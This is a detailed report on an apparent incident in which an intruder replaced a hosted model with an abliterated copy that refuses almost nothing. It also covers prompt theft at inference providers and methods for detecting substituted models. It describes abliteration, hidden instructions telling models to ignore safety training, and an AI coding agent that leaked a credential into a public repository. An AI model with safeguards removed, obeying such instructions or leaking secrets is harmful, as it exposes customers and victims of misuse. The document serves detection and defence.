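The models may explain the difference. V4.1 Flash has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest model in any of these comparisons, and abliterated copies differ from one another. The small-model results are a reason to want the company's actual scores, but they are not evidence that its summary is wrong.

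### Changes in judgment

Capability tests use questions with right answers, so they can miss a change in how a model behaves when no answer is clearly right. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such a change by asking models to predict whether a stock would rise or fall over the following week, a task on which they could do little better than guess. The study covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. It tested two original models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, and an abliterated copy of each, asking each model five times per case, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Every model received the same instructions and evidence.

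Neither original model ever refused, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. The abliterated copies still predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Each model also had to write a sentence against its own decision, and both copies used fewer words expressing uncertainty in that sentence than the originals did. For Qwen, the rate dropped from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words.

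The effect on confidence was less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Gemma copy's average stated confidence fell by 0.008, while the Qwen copy's rose by 0.109. None of the four models showed any real skill at prediction, so the Qwen copy became more confident without becoming more accurate. This suggests that its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) got worse.

Fafuła found almost no loss in the ability to follow instructions, which fits the company's τ-bench result. All four models always produced answers in the required format. The only notable decline was in the Gemma copy. When asked what would change its mind, it gave a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, down from 95%.

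This is one researcher's draft on two fairly small models, and he took both abliterated copies from the same creator. He registered his prediction about optimism before running the experiment but settled the word list for the wording result afterward, so the optimism result is more credible. He also had to discard an early set of results because the abliterated Gemma copy came with an outdated chat template that garbled the instructions. That problem should not have arisen at Prime Intellect, which says its template did not change.

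Nobody has published a similar test of the substitute. If it shifted in the same way, a customer who used V4.1 Flash to rate loan applications or summarize risks could have received different judgments, even if they never sent a request that the original would refuse. GPQA Diamond and τ-bench probably would not detect this.

### Two example customers

Two invented companies show what it would take to follow Prime Intellect's advice that customers who relied on refusals should review their outputs.

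The first operator runs a public chatbot and passes every answer through its own output filter. The advice still applies to it, because the filter received more harmful answers during the incident. Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful answers, and users send 1,000 requests like those in HarmBench. The original model would refuse 825 of them and answer 175, and the filter would miss about 9 of those answers. The substitute would answer nearly all 1,000, and the filter would miss about 50. Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining filters with refusals because either can fail.

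This company should start with the filter's records for the 53 hours. If the filter blocked unusually many answers to one user, the company should examine the answers it let through to that user. It should then sample answers on subjects the filter doesn't cover. For example, a filter for weapons and malware might pass a message written to harass somebody. If the chatbot can take actions, the company needs to find out whether the filter checked the instructions for those actions or only the text shown to users. If people used the chatbot for ratings or forecasts, it would be sensible to rerun some of these on the original model, because a safety filter wouldn't detect a change in judgment.

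The second company offers a coding agent to outside developers. It has no filter and relied on V4.1 Flash to refuse requests for malware. It should check every saved conversation that the affected endpoint may have handled, but it doesn't have to read them all. It can send the saved requests to a trusted copy of the original model, without letting that copy run commands, and set aside the requests that the copy refuses. Sending each request a few times is safer than sending it once, because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. This costs little at providers' prices for V4.1 Flash.

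The company can then read the substitute's answers to the requests it has set aside, and check whether the agent ran the code, saved it to a shared project or sent it to someone. The company should also check any limits it had set in its instructions, such as which files the agent could change. The τ-bench result suggests that the substitute still followed such limits, but the agent's records of its changes are better evidence. If the company saved no conversations, it can give its users the dates and ask them to check the code they received.

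## What was observed at other inference providers

On 19 November, the day Prime Intellect published its notice, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos reported that outsiders had been stealing customers' prompts from other inference providers. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, described what happened after his team planted decoys in about two million prompts. The study covers the same months as the Prime Intellect incident but a different kind of failure, in which thieves read customers' prompts. Nobody has reported that they changed a model.

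### How the decoys worked

HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, and his team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of decoy credentials, which security researchers call canary tokens. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists host names, links, passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, none of which existed anywhere else. The AWS keys worked but opened an empty account.

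If someone later opened a link or tried a key, the researchers could look up which prompt had contained it, and when and where they had sent that prompt. Nobody could plausibly have guessed a decoy, so a person or a program must have read the prompt.

Identifying who read a prompt is harder. A prompt sent through a router passes through several companies' machines, and each company can see the full text. The researchers have to know which path the prompt took before they can blame any one company.

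Links are also weaker evidence than credentials. A program may open a link automatically, for example to check it for malware, but there are few innocent reasons to log in with a stranger's key. An unused decoy shows little, because a thief can copy a prompt without trying anything in it. If a thief copied every prompt but had only a 1% chance of trying each key, researchers who planted 200 keys would still have a 13% chance of seeing none of them used (0.99²⁰⁰).

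### Theft at three providers

Dragos found signs of break-ins at three or more providers, which it does not name. The earliest dates from mid-July, and none of the three knew about the theft until the researchers told them. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because these traveled alongside the decoys.

The largest case involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. The team had sent each key only once, to a single provider, during a few short periods in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attacker took all of these requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attacker must have been copying requests on arrival, before they reached the machines that run the models.

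The attacker started using some of the keys within hours, looking for stored files and more credentials and trying to add new users to the account to keep access. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this produced tens of thousands of AWS requests. On 1 November the attacker also started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing defenses, but only to confirm that the stolen keys still worked.

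Dragos thinks one attacker may have been inside two of the providers at once, because someone used secrets from both on the same rented server. That is reasonable, but someone who bought the secrets from two separate thieves would have left the same trace.

In the two smaller cases, the stolen requests included some that the researchers had marked for zero data retention. That setting tells a provider not to store requests, but it doesn't stop an intruder from copying them as they arrive.

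Before Dragos contacted them, all three providers could have truthfully said that they had no evidence of stolen prompts. Prime Intellect's similar statement deserves more weight because the company made it after examining an intrusion it knew about.

### Resellers that kept prompts

Some prompts leaked without any break-in. On one marketplace, which Dragos does not name, anyone can offer access to a model, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Sellers can turn on request logging and read the prompts. The sellers the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tried several of the AWS keys from the same computer.

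The researchers had sent one of those keys only through a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Even if a customer had carefully checked the router's privacy policy, a stranger would still have read any prompt that was forwarded.

The team also traced about 2,000 request paths and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. This is the study's closest parallel to the Prime Intellect incident because the seller changed the prompts the model received, not just who could read them. The Hacker News reports the finding but does not say what the hidden text contained.

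### An AI lab that opened the links

Dragos also describes a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts that the researchers had marked ZDR or "no data collection". The same systems opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models, so choosing an American host did not stop prompts from reaching the lab.

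Dragos's study does not name the lab, but it was probably MiniMax. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on Moore, that unknown parties accessed confidential data sent to MiniMax, even though users had forbidden the company to store it. OpenRouter also removed MiniMax's ZDR label, according to Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026).

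MiniMax replied on 24 November with a more limited account. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, the company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax acknowledges that some of these requests were marked ZDR. It says it recorded only links and IP addresses and, apart from the opened links, found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It has turned the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs.

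This explanation fits the main finding well, since a security scanner would open links in bulk and ignore privacy settings unless someone had programmed it to respect them. The practice could still do harm, because some private documents open for anyone who has the link, so a link can be as sensitive as a password. MiniMax also deleted the recorded links, which an outside investigator could have used to check its account.

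Software running on another company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories that the researchers had mentioned only in prompts to this lab's models. This is harder to interpret, but MiniMax's scanner might explain it if the scanner ran partly on rented machines.

Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But that person could also have found the full link in a log of links, and MiniMax says it kept one. The Hacker News does not specify whether the prompt went to MiniMax. If it did, the people in the chat may have been employees looking into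 Dragos's complaint.

Companies that resell MiniMax's models have had to warn their own customers. Novita published a notice titled *Privacy notice regarding MiniMax requests on Novita*. Atlas Cloud went further than MiniMax did, advising anyone who had used three MiniMax models on its platform to treat every secret in their requests as exposed and to revoke any keys or passwords they had sent.

Like the lab, one large American provider returned to the links. It was still opening one more than two months after the researchers had included that link in a single request to the provider's search service. A search service has to open links to work, but the provider could only have returned months later if it had stored the address.

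### Together's leaked samples

Together AI, an American inference provider, disclosed on 21 November that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts. The company attributed this to a mistake by an AI coding agent. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent had put a credential into one of the company's public code repositories. The credential gave access to a private Hugging Face repository where Together kept prompts it had collected while testing its software.

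The prompts came from requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on four days in June and July. Together says it was authorized to collect them for testing. The prompts included five decoys planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples, something decoys can reveal.

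Dragos has not confirmed that Together is one of its three providers. The dates are consistent with this, since the last of the four days was 14 July and the earliest of the three thefts dates from mid-July. But Together describes an outsider who reached a stored collection of prompts, while the reports on Dragos's study describe attackers inside the providers.

Unlike Prime Intellect, which says it logs no requests, Together had kept samples that an outsider could download later.

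### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers from its platform, withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

Neither number is a count of proven violations. The 125 endpoints include some that OpenRouter removed only as a precaution. The three removed providers may not be the companies involved in the three break-ins, since OpenRouter says only that it removed them on the basis of its own investigations. It could also have removed a provider for ignoring privacy settings.

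OpenRouter no longer sends prompts from customers who require zero data retention in their requests to the 125 endpoints that lost eligibility. Customers who only turned off training in their account settings have less protection, because that setting excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them.

OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers, and is checking network paths for requests that providers forward to third parties. An endpoint has to pass validation before it becomes eligible again. Until now, a ZDR label has depended heavily on the provider's word, so regular tests would be an improvement. However, all of this work concerns where prompts go, and the announcement mentions no test of whether an endpoint is running the advertised model.

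### Stolen prompts and replaced models

The thefts were failures of confidentiality, while the replacement at Prime Intellect was a failure of integrity. A check designed for one can easily miss the other:

| Event | Would decoys reveal it? | Would a test of refusals reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies prompts | Yes, if someone uses a decoy | No |
| A reseller logs prompts | Yes, if someone uses a decoy | No |
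| A lab's system opens links | Yes | No |
| A seller adds hidden text to prompts | No | Only if the text changes what the model refuses |
| An intruder installs an abliterated copy | No | Yes |

If Dragos had sent a thousand of its prompts to Prime Intellect's endpoint on 9 November, the substitute model would have answered them. If nobody was copying prompts, nobody would have tried the keys in them, and the researchers would have seen nothing unusual. A refusal test at the provider involved in the largest theft would likewise have missed the theft, because the attacker copied requests before they reached a model, and the model would have refused as usual.

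The two kinds of failure can still have the same cause, since administrative access may allow both. Decoys sent to Prime Intellect during the incident would therefore have helped check the company's statement that it found no evidence of copying. The statement would have been in serious doubt if someone had used a decoy, and mildly supported if nobody had. Neither company has said whether Dragos's prompts reached the affected endpoint.

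### What the study leaves open

Dragos's results cannot show how common these failures are. The team chose widely used services rather than a random sample of providers, so the three break-ins do not give a rate for the industry. Neither does the share of decoys stolen, which depends on where and when the researchers sent them. There may also have been more than three break-ins, because the team would not have noticed a thief who never used a decoy.

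The study also does not show how often providers substituted models. A used key shows that somebody read the prompt, but not which model answered it, so a provider could have passed all of Dragos's tests while serving the wrong weights throughout.

None of the published accounts of these incidents describes an outsider replacing a hosted model. Neither does the list of recent security failures in *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), which includes breaches at Lightning AI and at Fireworks, an inference provider whose breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. This is weak evidence that the Prime Intellect case is unusual, because the list describes each event in only a few words and omits the Prime Intellect incident, which had been public for 11 days. A replaced model may also be less likely to be discovered than a stolen key, which somebody eventually tries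 to use.

No public evidence connects the Prime Intellect incident to the thefts. The attacker in the largest theft was still testing keys on 1 November, only a week before the replacement began, but the known behavior differs. That attacker collected credentials and tried to use them, while the party at Prime Intellect installed a model that anyone could download and is not known to have stolen anything. Establishing a link would require more specific evidence, such as the same rented server or the same tools appearing in both cases. Dragos has published two identifiers for the ARTEX tool that other companies can look for in their records, but Prime Intellect has not published any technical traces of its intruder that outsiders could compare with them.

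## Detecting a changed model from its answers

Neither company has said whether a customer noticed the substitute. Customers would have had few clues in ordinary use, since the model's name stayed the same and Prime Intellect reported no effect on its two capability benchmarks. A suspicious customer could have run a black-box audit, a test that uses only the requests sent and the answers received. Researchers have published several such audits since 2024, mostly to catch hosts that serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

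### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two different answers to one question don't show that two models wrote them. An auditor therefore collects many answers from the endpoint and many from a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether one model could plausibly have produced both sets. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state this as a choice between two hypotheses:

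- **Same model:** for every prompt, the endpoint gives each possible answer with the same probability as the advertised model.
- **Different model:** for at least some prompts, the probabilities differ.

The auditor can report a difference that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or miss a real one. Researchers usually fix the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and compare audits by detection rate, the share of changed endpoints each one detects.

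The approach goes back to Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. From these counts they calculate a distance between the two sets:

distance = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the endpoint's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

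If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. The auditor reports a difference if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

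Gao and colleagues tried this on five models by asking for continuations of 25 short Wikipedia passages. With an average of 10 answers per passage, each up to 50 tokens long, they detected copies they had quantized or watermarked at a median rate of 77.4%. They then audited commercial hosts of Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released.

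### Honest differences between hosts

Such a difference doesn't prove that a host is running the wrong weights. Cai and colleagues ran two models on their own machines and compared the answers to 100 questions with those from several hosts. They turned off the random choice of words, but the outputs never matched exactly. The researchers attribute this to small variations in how graphics processors calculate and differences between hosts' software.

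Cai and colleagues also compared the main kinds of audit on quantized models, which differ only slightly from the originals:

- They trained a program to recognize which version had written a text, using 10,000 samples from each. It was right about half the time, no better than a coin toss, although the same method can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.
- They asked each model 500 times who it was. The models named their family and developer but could not reliably give their size or precision.
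- Benchmark scores barely moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.
- The test from *Model Equality Testing* had a detection rate below 20% for smaller models. For larger ones it did better, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy, the rate fell to about 5%, which is what false alarms alone would produce.
- Token probabilities, the numbers from which a model picks each word, were the most sensitive signal. To use them, an auditor needs a copy of the weights and a host that reveals the numbers, and many hosts reveal few or none.

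Two of these methods would have been almost useless for detecting the substitute at Prime Intellect. Its benchmark scores were about the same as the original's, and an abliterated copy of a DeepSeek model presumably still names DeepSeek as its developer when asked.

Audits can also mistake a change in settings for a change of model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five models with various temperatures (the setting for randomness), background instructions and reference texts, as an honest company might when building a product. The test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly reported a different model in 29 of 30 trials. Three other published audits gave 6, 19 and 23 false alarms in the same 30 trials.

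Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit that allows for such differences. They run each answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model and measure how surprising its tokens are to that copy:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

A change of settings tends to shift *z* for all the answers together, while a substitute that handles only some requests produces a few answers that stand out. The researchers therefore first find the temperature at which *z* averages about zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and then count the answers whose *z* is still above 3. They set the alarm threshold by running the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the highest limit any of them required. In the main tests, this allowed 5 to 8 such answers out of 200.

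The audit raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. The table gives its detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models they audited, using 200 requests and answers of up to 30 tokens. In each row, another model answers a share of the requests.

| Model answering instead | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
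|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release, same size) | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (related model) | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller related model) | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (unrelated model) | 76% | 100% | 100% |

V4.1 Flash appears here only as a stand-in for other models, so the last row doesn't describe the Prime Intellect case. The first row is more relevant because the previous release is the closest relative of the advertised model. The previous release was also the hardest to detect. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the detection rate at a 10% share from 33% to 62%. But when the previous release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers, the rate never rose above 7%.

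The audit also depends on a good list of legitimate settings. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, which some hosts apply, the false alarm rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. An endpoint whose operator openly adds background instructions triggered alarms in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Even a careful audit may therefore detect a change in instructions rather than in weights.

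### Substitutes of equal size and ability

Abliteration edits a model's existing weights, so the abliterated copy at Prime Intellect was not a cheaper model. It would have been about as large as the original and known much the same facts, which makes some of the most impressive published results on detection less relevant.

Fang and colleagues collect obscure factual questions, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical, that the advertised model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. They then check whether the endpoint gives the same answers. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the audit caught all 155 substitutions of a model that was cheaper or in the same price class, with no false alarms in 16 checks of the correct model. When the substitute was in a more expensive class, the audit missed 13 of 85 cases, because a stronger model can reproduce many of the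 weaker one's answers. An abliterated copy learned its facts in the same training as the original, so it would probably give nearly all the same answers, including the wrong ones.

It is also unclear how well single-word tests would detect an edited model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identified models by how often they gave each possible one-token answer to a set of simple tasks. Across 165 models and about 326,000 requests, the method had an error rate of 7.3% at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. With about 120 requests per check, the rate was 10.6%. These figures measure how well the method verifies a model's identity among many different models. An edited copy could be much closer to the original than any of those models.

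Experiments with fine-tuned copies are closer to the Prime Intellect case. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, which changes its weights but not its size. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. Their audit detected the change more than half the time after a single training pass through the examples, so fine-tuning on one subject can alter a model's answers on unrelated ones.

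In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied the case closest to the missing refusals. They took 100 prompts from real conversations and requested one answer to each from the endpoint and 100 from a trusted copy. They scored each answer by how far down its tokens appeared in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, then ranked the endpoint's answer among the other 100. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so too many high or low ranks indicate a different model.

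The researchers fine-tuned two small models on 500 examples of answers to harmful questions, and separately on 500 harmless instructions. The audit detected both kinds of change within the first of five passes through the examples. It also detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety training, with a detection rate of 86 to 90% when averaged over all shares of affected requests from none to all. The audit used ordinary prompts, so a customer could run one like it without asking for anything forbidden. But it also detected harmless training, so a customer could learn from it that the model had changed but not whether the change was dangerous.

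Customers also need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and a model as large as V4.1 Flash is difficult to run. The methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Mei and colleagues both require token probabilities from the customer's own copy. The test from *Model Equality Testing* needs only answers, which another host could supply if it serves the same version. DeepSeek's own service would have been a poor choice in November if Prime Intellect was still running the September weights, because DeepSeek had switched to the October update.

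*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no trusted copy of the model because it compares an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. The method uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can make one of the two words stop appearing.

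This makes the method very sensitive. Even when the only change was a single step of further training on one example, it gave the changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Abliteration probably changes the weights more than such a step does, so the method would have had a good chance of detecting the substitute. The researchers estimate that hourly checks of a typical endpoint would cost about $0.52 a year.

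The drawback is that the method reacts to any change. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. One matched a host's public announcement that it was redirecting an old model's name to a newer model. To exclude brief disturbances, they counted only changes with at least four stable days before and after. The replacement at Prime Intellect lasted just over two days, so it would not have counted, although the daily readings might still have shown it.

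None of these black-box studies set out to detect an abliterated copy. Fafuła's comparison of abliterated models with their originals on stock predictions provides some indirect evidence that ordinary prompts could detect one. The models also had to choose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks. The original Qwen model chose one week about 95% of the time, and its abliterated copy about 55% of the time. The copy was therefore about nine times as likely to choose a longer horizon, even though the task involved no refusals. But both Gemma models chose one week more than 99% of the time, so the same question would have been useless for Gemma. An auditor would have to find out which questions work for each model, and would need the abliterated copy to do so.

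In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) measured how differently a model processes harmful and harmless prompts internally, and how its weights differ from those of a trusted original. Together, these measurements caught 53 of 57 abliterated models and wrongly flagged about 14% of 37 models with ordinary modifications. A host or a site that distributes models could use this test, but a customer who sees only the model's answers could not.

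### Counting answers to forbidden requests

A customer worried specifically about missing refusals can check for them without a general test, by sending requests that the original model nearly always refuses and counting how many get an answer. Fafuła used this kind of check to confirm that he had labeled his models correctly. With just six sensitive prompts, the original models refused all or nearly all, while the abliterated copies refused 0 to 17%.

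Prime Intellect's results on JailbreakBench, where the original refused 98 of 100 prompts and the substitute refused 1, show how quickly such evidence builds up. A randomly chosen prompt has a probability of 0.02 of getting an answer from the original and 0.99 from the substitute. One answer therefore favors the substitute by about 50 to 1:

0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5

If the probes are independent, the ratios multiply, so two answers favor the substitute by about 2,450 to 1. A refusal favors the original by 98 to 1 (0.98 / 0.01).

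The probability of a replacement depends on both these ratios and how likely one was to begin with. If the customer initially thinks the chance of a replacement on any given day is 1 in 10,000, the probability rises to about 20% after two answered probes and about 92% after a third.

The task becomes harder if only some of the endpoint's deployments run the substitute. When a tenth of requests reach it, the probability that a probe gets an answer is:

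0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.117

An answer is only about 6 times as likely under a partial replacement as under the original model alone (0.117 / 0.02), and a refusal is almost no evidence either way. The customer therefore has to send more probes and count the answers. In 40 probes, the original alone would give 0.8 answers on average, and the mixture would give 4.7. If the customer raises an alarm at three or more answers, the binomial distribution gives a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a detection rate of 86%.

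The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Share of requests reaching the substitute | Probes | Alarm if at least | False alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 2 answers | 0.04% | 98% |
| A quarter | 20 | 3 answers | 0.7% | 93% |
| A tenth | 40 | 3 answers | 4.6% | 86% |
| A tenth | 100 | 7 answers | 0.4% | 96% |

The last row is better for daily testing than the one above it, because a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce only one or two false alarms a year, compared with about 17 at 4.6%. The extra probes cost little. At the highest price posted for V4.1 Flash in November, sending 100 short prompts would cost well under a cent, plus a charge for the answers.

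### Objections to refusal probes

These calculations assume that every probe provides new information, but often it doesn't. Suppose the original model always answers the same 2 of the 100 prompts and always refuses the other 98. If a customer picks one prompt, gets an answer and sends the same prompt again, the second answer adds nothing, so the evidence stays at 50 to 1 instead of rising to 2,450 to 1. The customer should use different prompts, after testing each one several times on a trusted copy and discarding any that the copy answers.

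Probes can also be linked because they reach the same machine. If the endpoint sends a whole burst of requests to one deployment, 100 refusals show only that this deployment was sound. Customers can reduce the problem by spreading probes over separate conversations and hours. In their audit for partial substitution, Fang and colleagues account for it by treating each group of up to ten questions sent together as one observation.

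The figure of 0.02 is uncertain because it comes from two answers in 100 prompts. Fang and colleagues allow for this by using the highest error rate plausible for the correct model at 99% confidence, which here would be about 8%. One answer would then favor the substitute by about 12 to 1, and two by about 150 to 1. A complete replacement would still be easy to detect, but a partial one would take more probes.

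Legitimate updates can also change what a model refuses. If an update raised the original's answer rate from 2% to 10%, the 100-probe test would raise a false alarm about 88% of the time. Counting answers alone would barely distinguish such an update from a substitute that handles a tenth of requests.

Sending each prompt several times can help distinguish an update from a partial replacement. After an update, the model would probably answer certain prompts nearly every time and keep refusing the rest. With a partial replacement, any prompt would get an answer about one time in ten, depending on which deployment received it. The customer can also send the same prompts to other hosts of the same version, since an intruder at one company wouldn't affect the others. The substitute removed nearly all refusals, which an update is unlikely to do.

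A host's terms of use may prohibit requests for forbidden content even as a test, and repeated attempts could lead the host to suspend the account. The simplest solution is to ask the host for permission. A customer can also choose mild examples and limit answers to about 30 tokens, which is usually enough to show whether the model is refusing but too short for much harmful detail. This limit works only if the visible answer starts right away, so the customer may have to turn off the model's reasoning.

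Requests that the model wrongly refuses would make even better probes, because a customer could send them without asking for anything harmful. The acceptable prompts in JailbreakBench are a good place to look for them. If V4.1 Flash consistently refuses some of these, an abliterated copy would probably answer them.

Companies with enough users may not need to send probes, because they can monitor refusals in their normal traffic. If a chatbot normally refuses 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no refusals is about 5% in 300 requests and about 0.004% in 1,000, so a complete replacement by a model that never refuses would soon be noticeable. If only a quarter of requests reached the substitute, refusals would fall to about 0.75%, and the company would need roughly 9,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A change in what users ask could produce the same drop, so the company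 would then have to test the model directly.

Customers who use a router need to make sure their probes reach the host they want to test, because the router may send each new conversation to a different one. If Prime Intellect had been running only the substitute and received 5% of a customer's probes, an answer would have had a probability of about 0.07, and the customer could not have told which host was responsible. Fang and colleagues avoided this by naming one provider for each model and turning off the option that passes failed requests to another. Customers can do the same, but they still can't choose among the deployments behind that provider's endpoint.

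Finally, a customer has to test while the changed model is in use. The replacement lasted 53 hours, so a daily test would have run two or three times during it, but a weekly test would have had only about a one-in-three chance of running at all.

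## Proving on the server which model is running

Customers have to infer which model they are using from its answers, but a provider holds the weights and can check them directly. Proving the result to anyone else is harder, as is relying on it when an intruder may control the machine that ran the check. Providers can use fingerprints of the weight files, evidence the server records while the model runs, or statements signed by protected hardware. Prime Intellect mentions none of these in its notice, so it is unclear whether its inference service used any of them.

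### Fingerprints and signatures of weight files

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file's entire contents. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file that matches the original's fingerprint.

A provider records the fingerprints when it first gets the model from a source it trusts. Whenever a server loads the model, it calculates the fingerprints again and stops if they don't match the recorded ones. This takes little time. A server that reads 2 gigabytes per second would read the 511 gigabytes of V4.1 Flash in a little over four minutes.

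A fingerprint doesn't show who made a file, so a developer can add a digital signature. The developer signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. In 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four other countries advised organizations that run AI systems to use fingerprints and digital signatures to check where files came from and whether anyone had changed them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common format for signing models in 2025.

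The server also needs a list of trusted signers, since the creator of an abliterated copy can sign it too. DeepSeek's signature would not cover weights that a provider has quantized, because quantization changes the files. The provider would have to sign its own version, and sign again after every update.

A check like this would have stopped an intruder at Prime Intellect who could only replace the weight files. But the intruder reportedly had administrative access, which often allows someone to change the check as well as the weights. If the same administrators control the files, the expected fingerprints and the alarm, a passed check proves little once an intruder has their access.

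The provider can improve on this by keeping the expected fingerprints and the signing key on a separate machine that the server's administrators cannot alter. That machine still depends on the server to report which files it loaded, and a compromised server may report this falsely. Some serving programs can also load new weights while they run, so a server that passed a check at loading on Friday could be running a different model by Sunday.

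Fingerprints are more reliable after an incident, when investigators can copy the files to a clean machine. The simplest way to establish that the substitute was a publicly available copy would be to compare its fingerprints with those of the public files, although Prime Intellect doesn't say how it established this.

### Evidence from the computation

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks a model's calculations instead of its files. It is meant to verify that an untrusted machine ran the promised model. Seven of the eight researchers worked at Prime Intellect.

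Before a model picks a token, its last layers produce a long list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, produces 4,096 of them per token. They depend on the weights and on all the text so far, so two models will normally have different activations even when they pick the same word. TOPLOC uses them as follows:

1. The provider takes the 128 largest activations and their positions, once for the prompt and again after every 32 new tokens.
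2. It compresses each set into a polynomial, an equation for a curve that passes through all 128 points. The 128 coefficients take up 2 bytes each. With one further number needed to decode them, the proof comes to 258 bytes.
3. A verifier with its own copy of the advertised model feeds in the prompt and the finished answer, and calculates the activations again.
4. The verifier compares its numbers with those in the proof.

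Storing all the activations for 32 tokens of the small Llama model would take about 262,000 bytes, roughly 1,000 times the size of the proof. The proof for a 1,000-token answer is about 8 kilobytes. Checking is also much faster than writing the answer, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together instead of one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect's report on a later model, gives a speedup of up to 100 times.

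Machines running the correct model don't all produce exactly the same activations, because graphics processors round their calculations slightly differently. Rounding affects small numbers most, so TOPLOC uses only the largest activations. Computers store each number as an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier accepts a proof if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas of the rest are close.

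| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different processors or software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction added | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

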